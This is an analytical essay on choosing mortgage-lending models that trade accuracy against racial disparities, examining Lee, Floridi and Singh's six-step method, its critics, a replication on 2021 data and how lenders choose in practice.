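Random forest beats naive Bayes on both indicators, so a lender who cares only about these two has no reason to pick naive Bayes, whatever weight each gets. The lender has to choose between CART and logistic regression. If the 3.8-point difference holds across the 9,350 black applicants in the sample, CART refuses about 355 more of them than logistic regression does.

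Lee and Floridi also ran the usual fairness metrics on the same models. Random forest had larger racial disparities than logistic regression on every metric except positive predictive parity, where it did better by about 30 percentage points. A lender would struggle to say how much those 30 points matter, but it deals with loans and refusals every day. That familiarity is the best argument for the method, provided that the indicators measure what their names suggest.

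### What "financial inclusion" measures here

The indicator for financial inclusion is the expected value of the lender's loans. Because the lender always has $1 billion, this is just the model's accuracy multiplied by $1 billion, and deciding by coin toss would score $500 million. Random forest's advantage of $55.27 million over naive Bayes therefore means that it is about 5.5 percentage points more accurate, and CART's advantage of $15.6 million means that it is about 1.6 points more accurate.

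The number of people who get mortgages does not rise either, because every model lends out the full $1 billion, enough for roughly 6,700 loans at the median of $150,000. The 368 extra loans are only a way of expressing greater accuracy. Accuracy counts correct refusals as well as correct approvals, and it is an average over all applicants, while this lender funds only the ones who look safest.

Another problem is that the models' accuracy measures only their agreement with the lenders of 2011. The data do not record whether anyone defaulted, and the public version leaves out credit scores, so Lee and Floridi assume that everyone those lenders approved repaid and everyone they refused would have defaulted. If a lender refused a creditworthy black applicant out of prejudice, a model that approved her would be marked wrong, and its score for financial inclusion would go down.

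This assumption is awkward in a study of racial bias, because Lee and Floridi themselves cite research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in which black and Hispanic applicants were 8% more likely to be refused than white applicants, even after the researchers accounted for differences in risk. The indicator is meant to favour models that widen access to credit, but it gives higher scores to models that copy the decisions of lenders who restricted it.

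The share of black applicants denied avoids this problem because it does not depend on who would have repaid. But for the same reason, a lender could lower it by approving loans that people cannot afford, which is the harm Liu and colleagues warned about.

The example also has no indicator for privacy or autonomy, although Lee and colleagues name autonomy as one of the three objectives for credit. All five models used the same features, so measuring how much personal data each one needs would have produced a tie, but measuring how easily staff could explain a decision would have shown differences. Lee and Floridi accept that a lender might reject random forest because it is harder to interpret than logistic regression. Random forest is arguably harder to interpret than naive Bayes too. If so, naive Bayes would no longer be dominated once interpretability was included, because whether a model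 is dominated depends on which objectives the organisation measures.

### The effect of a balanced sample

In the full data, lenders approved 75.6% of applications. Lee and Floridi used equal numbers of approvals and denials to make accuracy easier to interpret, but this distorts the approval rates. In their sample, lenders approved 52% of white applicants and 29% of black applicants. They divided the black approval rate by the white rate, got 55.8%, and concluded that the data fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

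Our own calculation gives a smaller gap. To restore the real proportions, each approved application has to count $0.756/0.5 = 1.512$ times and each denied one $0.244/0.5 = 0.488$ times. If $a$ is a group's approval rate in the sample, its corrected rate is

$$\frac{1.512\,a}{1.512\,a + 0.488\,(1-a)}.$$

This gives approval rates of 77.0% for white applicants and 55.9% for black applicants, a ratio of about 72.5%. As a check, the same weights reduce the black share of applicants from 9.35% to about 7.3%, close to the 7.1% in the full data. Lenders still fail the four-fifths rule, but by 7.5 percentage points rather than 24.

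Correcting the sample's proportions also affects the comparison of models. In the balanced sample, a lender who approved everyone would agree with past decisions half the time and score $500 million. With the real proportions, that lender would score $756 million and still deny no black applicants. Models that approve more people would generally gain from the correction, so the ranking of the five might change, and random forest might not dominate naive Bayes.

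Lee and Floridi anticipated such complaints. They say several times that their study demonstrates a method and draws no empirical conclusions about discrimination, so it does not need a representative sample. They also invite others to replace their assumptions when better data are available. This is a fair defence of the 2020 study, but it works less well for the March 2021 preprint by Lee, Floridi and Singh. The preprint repeats the figures for CART and logistic regression as "concrete stakes" for the decision-maker without mentioning the balanced sample or the assumption that past lenders were always right. A manager who read only the later paper could easily think that choosing CART would put 103 more families into homes.

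### Recording the choice

Step six should produce a written justification as well as a model. Lee and colleagues suggest that a lender could use the justification to show a regulator why it preferred one model to the reasonable alternatives. For details, they cite *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), which draws on English administrative law. When a judge reviews a public body's decision, the main question is usually whether the body followed a proper process, not whether the judge would have decided the same way. Cobbe and colleagues want public and private organisations to keep the records needed to review automated decisions in this way.

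They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Commissioning records would cover the first part of the six-step method, including the system's purpose and any assessment of its likely effects. During model building, developers would note where the data came from, which models they tried and discarded, and how each one performed. They would also record how they defined and measured objectives such as fairness, and managers would sign off on the important choices.

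A record of the mortgage example would contain the assumption about past lenders, the balanced sample and the formula for expected value. A reviewer could then see that "financial inclusion" was actually a measure of accuracy, which would not be clear from the indicators alone. Record-keeping is therefore more important to the method than its brief mention in the 2021 paper suggests.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that too many records can overwhelm reviewers, and that detailed files about applicants create privacy risks. They ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate to the need and understandable to whoever will read it. They also admit that even good records may reveal little about a company's business model or its power over the people it makes decisions about.

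The six steps end when the lender chooses a model, but Cobbe and colleagues also cover its use, consequences and audit. They insist on records of what staff do in practice, because it often departs from the manual. Lee also looked beyond the choice of model in her doctoral thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle* (2022), which Singh supervised. She organised it by phases of development: design, build, test and monitor. Trade-offs between objectives belong to the design phase. Later chapters cover finding biases, matching remedies to their sources, and adjusting a model when its input data or assumptions change.

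For a mortgage lender, one such assumption concerns house prices. Lee and Floridi chose applications from 2011 because prices then rose for those borrowers, so any default would probably reflect the borrower's own circumstances rather than a wider shock. A lender who chose a model using data from a period of rising prices would need to score the candidate models again when prices fell.

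## Objections to the method and a repeat of the mortgage study on newer data

### The price of a percentage point

In the sixth step, the lender chooses the model that best fits its values. Buijsman objects that Lee, Floridi and Singh give little guidance on how to choose. He thinks a theory of fairness should recommend an option and give a moral reason for it. In his view, *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* clarifies what is at stake but offers no standard for weighing one concern against another.

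The mortgage study illustrates the problem. When Lee and Floridi compared CART with logistic regression, CART's expected value was $15.6 million higher, but its denial rate for black applicants was also 3.8 percentage points higher. The two models break even at

$$\frac{\text{\$15.6 million}}{3.8} \approx \text{\$4.1 million per percentage point},$$

or about 27 median loans. A lender willing to give up more than that to lower black denials by one point should choose logistic regression, and a lender willing to give up less should choose CART. Neither can learn from the six steps whether its price is right.

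The dollar figure is also partly arbitrary because it is accuracy multiplied by the lender's assumed capital. Doubling that capital to $2 billion would double the break-even price to $8.2 million per point. Without the dollar conversion, the lender is trading about 0.4 points of accuracy for each point of black denials. That trade-off is not much easier to judge than the choice between 3% more positive predictive parity and 5% more equal odds, which Lee, Floridi and Singh used to show how unhelpful fairness metrics can be.

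### A Rawlsian answer

One way to get a definite answer is to score each model on several moral principles and weight each principle by the probability that it is true. Michele Loi and Markus Christen proposed this for insurance in 2021. Buijsman replies that nobody knows how to set these probabilities, and that choosing between moral theories may be harder than choosing between two kinds of error.

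He prefers to work out what a single theory, Rawls's, recommends. For access to jobs and education he applies fair equality of opportunity, which he thinks usually favours demographic parity, sometimes only among people who are alike in legitimate respects. For most other decisions, including loans, he applies the difference principle. Under this principle, the lender should choose the model that gives the worst-off people the highest absolute welfare, even if another model is more accurate or treats groups more equally.

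Buijsman thinks the lender should also concentrate on the most harmful error, which he takes to be a loan that the borrower cannot repay. (He calls this a false positive, but it is a false negative in the terms used here.) In lung cancer diagnosis, he expects a missed case to do more harm than a false alarm, as long as doctors confirm the result before treating anyone. He also wants developers to check how a model affects poor people, whom the usual lists of protected characteristics leave out.

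Buijsman calls the mortgage study's two indicators "the wrong ones" by this standard. A lender could approve more loans, including more to black applicants, and still leave everyone worse off if enough borrowers defaulted. This is a fair criticism of the black denial rate, which ignores repayment. It is less fair to the other indicator, which he describes as the total value of approved loans. That indicator actually measures accuracy, so it would fall if a model approved many people whom the study counts as defaulters.

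Buijsman would look instead at the net effect on black applicants, counting both good and bad loans. Suppose CART refuses 355 black applicants whom logistic regression would approve. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a loan raises a borrower's credit score on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If at least 237 of the 355 would have repaid, logistic regression is better for black applicants, and the lender should choose it despite the $15.6 million cost, unless that would put it out of business. If fewer would have repaid, CART is better. The mortgage data do not record defaults, so nobody can tell which is true.

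Buijsman's own example has the same weakness. He takes figures from Zou and Khern-am-nuai, whose fairer algorithm approved 12,494 black applicants instead of 4,722, while its false positive rate (in his sense) rose by 362%. He suspects that many of the extra borrowers would end up in debt. But those false positives are disagreements with past lenders, not observed defaults. He also says that lending to black applicants rose by $1,273 million, but his figures for the number and average size of loans give $827 million. That is still more than the $740 million that other applicants lose, so the slip doesn't affect his argument.

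A lender that follows Buijsman gets clearer guidance but gives up neutrality. A utilitarian manager would object to a rule that accepts a large loss to most customers for a small gain to the worst off, and someone who thinks people should get what they deserve would reject it for other reasons. Buijsman accepts that other theories would lead to other choices, and hopes that philosophers will work those out too. He also admits that no single measure of welfare suits every decision, and suggests starting with the good at stake, such as loans or health.

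### Whose values decide

Lee, Floridi and Singh could reply that their method is meant to expose the judgement rather than make it. A lender that picks CART for its higher expected value reveals that it values a one-point cut in black denials at less than $4.1 million, and a regulator can ask why. Merely reporting a "pass" from a fairness toolkit would not prompt that question. This is a good reply to the demand for a formula, because building Rawls's theory into a credit model would not settle the disagreement about his theory.

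The reply is weaker if only the lender sees the figures. In the six steps, the model must reflect "the decision-maker's values", while customers and regulators have only "potential input". The black applicants whom CART would refuse have the most to lose, but they have no say in the trade-off. The lender also has an interest in the result, since its "financial inclusion" score is its own expected return. In the earlier study, Lee and Floridi acknowledged that the lender's "sole authority" was an assumption, and that policy-makers would have to consider several parties' objectives. The six steps include no procedure for settling disagreements between those parties.

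### When a trade-off is not a conflict of values

So far, both sides have assumed that the lender really must give up one good thing to get another. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, questions this assumption. The mathematics is simple. Let $M$ be all the models a developer could build, $M_C$ those that satisfy a fairness constraint, and $E(m)$ the prediction error of model $m$. Since $M_C$ is part of $M$,

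$$\min_{m \in M} E(m) \le \min_{m \in M_C} E(m).$$

The best fair model can therefore match the best model overall but never beat it. It does not follow that society must accept worse decisions in exchange for fairness, though many writers conclude this.

One reason is that the data may not measure what people care about. Fazelpour cites an American health algorithm that used spending on patients to measure their medical need. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of black patients, so a better measure would have made the predictions fairer and more accurate about need. The same could be true of the mortgage study, where accuracy means agreement with the lenders of 2011. If those lenders turned away creditworthy black applicants, the $15.6 million overstates what a lender would lose by choosing logistic regression, and the true loss might be zero.

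Another reason is that models often advise people instead of replacing them. A loan officer may make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes are easy to spot. Fazelpour draws on research about teams, where the best group does not always contain the best individuals.

Updating a model can also worsen the decisions people make with it, even if the new version is more accurate overall, because it may make new mistakes in cases where users had learned to trust the model.

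Fazelpour accepts that values conflict, and expects a closer look to reveal some new conflicts. The argument is partly consistent with the advice of Lee, Floridi and Singh that organisations look for biases and change their business practices before comparing models. But it also means that a precise price, such as $4.1 million per point, can mislead if the lender has not fixed its data first.

### The mortgage study on 2021 data

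In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues repeated the comparison on mortgage applications from 2021. They work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, and Durham University. They used the same five types of model, the same sampling method and the same imaginary lender with $1 billion, and kept the assumption that past lenders were always right.

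The table shows the gaps between white and black applicants on three fairness metrics, in percentage points. A smaller gap is better.

| Model | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates | Positive predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| CART | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

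As with the 2011 data, random forest had larger gaps than logistic regression on every metric except positive predictive parity, where it did much better. The equal odds figures are less reliable. Samad and colleagues define equal odds as the average of two gaps. For random forest, that average should be about 33.5 points, but they report 24, the same as for equal opportunity.

Random forest was again the most accurate model, with a median accuracy just above 67%, and naive Bayes was the least accurate. Random forest had denied fewer black applicants than naive Bayes in 2011, but in 2021, with race left out of both models, it denied more. Random forest therefore no longer dominated naive Bayes, and a lender choosing between them had to weigh accuracy against denials of black applicants.

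A lender therefore cannot assume that a ranking from one dataset will hold in another. If it had ruled out naive Bayes because of the 2011 results, it would have missed an option that refused fewer black applicants ten years later. The reason for the reversal is unclear because both the mortgage market and the list of features had changed. For example, Lee and Floridi included the lender's federal regulator, which Samad and colleagues did not.

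Samad and colleagues conclude that the original framework is robust. They show that other researchers can reuse it, but they tested only its last two steps, scoring models and choosing one. They took the objectives and indicators from the earlier study and did not work through the layers of inequality, the sources of bias or the possible remedies. They also left the final choice open, suggesting three of the five models (CART, random forest or k-nearest neighbours) for a lender that wants a balance. This supports Buijsman's complaint about step six.

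Their defence of the assumption about past lenders is also weak. They point out that American law requires credit data to be as accurate as possible, but a lender can have an accurate file on an applicant and still refuse a loan that the applicant would have repaid.

Samad and colleagues also ran each model with race as an input. This generally raised the expected value of loans and often lowered denials of black applicants, and naive Bayes with race had the lowest black denial rate. In the 2011 data, adding race had tended to raise black denials slightly. Lenders could not use the models that include race, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars them from considering race in credit decisions.

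### Less discriminatory algorithms

A lender may be able to reduce the harm to one group without losing any accuracy. Researchers use the term model multiplicity for the fact that many different models can predict about equally well. Fazelpour defines the set of accurate models as

$$M_A = \{m \in M : E(m) \le E(m^*) + \epsilon\},$$

where $m^*$ is the most accurate model and $\epsilon$ is the extra error the developer will tolerate. If some model in this set also satisfies the fairness constraint, fairness costs at most $\epsilon$ in accuracy.

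In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, suppose the lender finds a second model that mistakenly refuses 30 more applicants in group A and 30 fewer in group B.

| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Loans granted | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Loans that default | 160 | 160 |
| Good applicants refused in group A | 40 of 900 (4.4%) | 70 of 900 (7.8%) |
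| Good applicants refused in group B | 120 of 700 (17.1%) | 90 of 700 (12.9%) |
| Group B's approval rate as a share of group A's | 78% | 84% |

The lender makes the same number of loans and has the same number of defaults, but it now passes the four-fifths rule. Lawyers call such an alternative a less discriminatory algorithm. However, 30 creditworthy people in group A no longer get loans. A lender has to search for such a model, and one may not exist.

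Most researchers search within one type of model, changing its settings and inputs many times. Samad and colleagues call this a vertical search, and propose that lenders start with a horizontal search across different types, which takes fewer resources. In practice, this means drawing Lee and Floridi's trade-off chart. But the five models in that chart were not equally accurate, so it shows trade-offs more clearly than it shows improvements that require no sacrifice. A search among random forests that are all about 67% accurate would be a better test of model multiplicity.

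### How lenders choose in practice

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers in American finance about what lenders do in practice. Two of the researchers work at Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and civil rights. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, but lenders differed widely in how they tested models and how hard they looked for alternatives.

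Most relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which the team removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Others would accept no loss of performance. One interviewee recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance measure as meaningful. Another thought this inconsistent, because the same firms might let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it.

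Managers on the business side usually made the final decision. An executive could reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Many firms therefore already make the kind of choice that Lee, Floridi and Singh describe, but they do not state the price they put on each reduction in disparity. Publishing a break-even figure would at least disclose that price.

However, the method would be hard to introduce at many of these firms, because it relies on developers and business owners examining inequalities together. Many lenders keep data on race away from developers because they fear using it would count as deliberate discrimination. At some firms, developers cannot even see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. A developer in that position could not draw the trade-off chart, because one of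 its axes is the black denial rate.

Written justifications also have limits. Black and colleagues found that some firms searched for alternatives mainly to produce documents that would satisfy an examiner. Interviewees said these examinations, which regulators conduct without waiting for a complaint, motivated them more than private lawsuits did. The sample did not include smaller lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers too favourably. Even so, the interviews suggest that lenders will take the sixth step seriously only if regulators have more than "potential input".

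Federal pressure has since weakened. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises many American lenders, said robust testing should include searches for less discriminatory algorithms. By June 2026 it had removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The CFPB had already said it would not pursue bias cases based on statistical evidence alone.

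The change does not settle what the Act requires. According to Black and colleagues, courts have consistently found that the Act prohibits disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages, also prohibits it. Borrowers can still sue under both laws, so lenders still have a legal reason to look for better models. But lenders have less reason to expect federal examiners to ask about that search, and the interviewees described the prospect of such questions as the main incentive.

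### A rival approach from economics

Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the ethical choice should be made outside the model. He compares fairness constraints on algorithms to price controls, which economists generally like less than targeted subsidies. In his view, an algorithm should predict as accurately as possible from all available data, including race. He thinks whoever uses the predictions should then set a separate cut-off for each group.

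Suppose a planner can grant $K$ loans. For applicants in group $g$ with characteristics $x$, let $\omega(g,x)$ be the chance of repayment and $F(g,x)$ the number of such people. The planner sets $a(g,x)$ to 1 to approve them or 0 to refuse them, and gives each group a weight $\phi_g$. The aim is to maximise

$$\sum_{g,x} \phi_g\,\omega(g,x)\,a(g,x)\,F(g,x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{g,x} a(g,x)\,F(g,x) \le K.$$

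The planner approves the applicants with the highest values of $\phi_g\,\omega(g,x)$ until the loans run out. If the last applicant approved has the value $\lambda$, the cut-off for group $g$ is $\lambda/\phi_g$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, applicants in a group with a weight of 1 need an 80% chance of repayment, and those in a group with a weight of 1.2 need 67%.

Gans draws on a result by Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues that, under reasonable conditions, accurate predictions with well-chosen cut-offs do at least as well as any algorithm subject to the usual fairness constraints. Accurate predictions can do better because they identify good applicants in a disadvantaged group whom a cruder model would miss.

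A model's denial rate depends on its cut-off as well as on the quality of its predictions. A lender that liked CART's accuracy could keep the model and lower the cut-off for everyone, which would reduce denials of black applicants, but neither mortgage study tried this.

American lenders cannot legally use a lower cut-off for one race. Doing so is an obvious example of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Yet Gans argues that his approach fits anti-discrimination law well because the law is mainly concerned with disparate treatment. He also reports that unconstrained algorithms with group cut-offs are 5% to 30% more accurate in practice, but cites no studies for this range.

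The planner must still choose the weights, and a weight of 1.2 needs as much justification as a price of $4.1 million per point. Gans would require organisations to state their criteria openly, and he suggests that regulators audit the resulting disparities. Such audits would mean more of the statistical scrutiny that the CFPB has been giving up.
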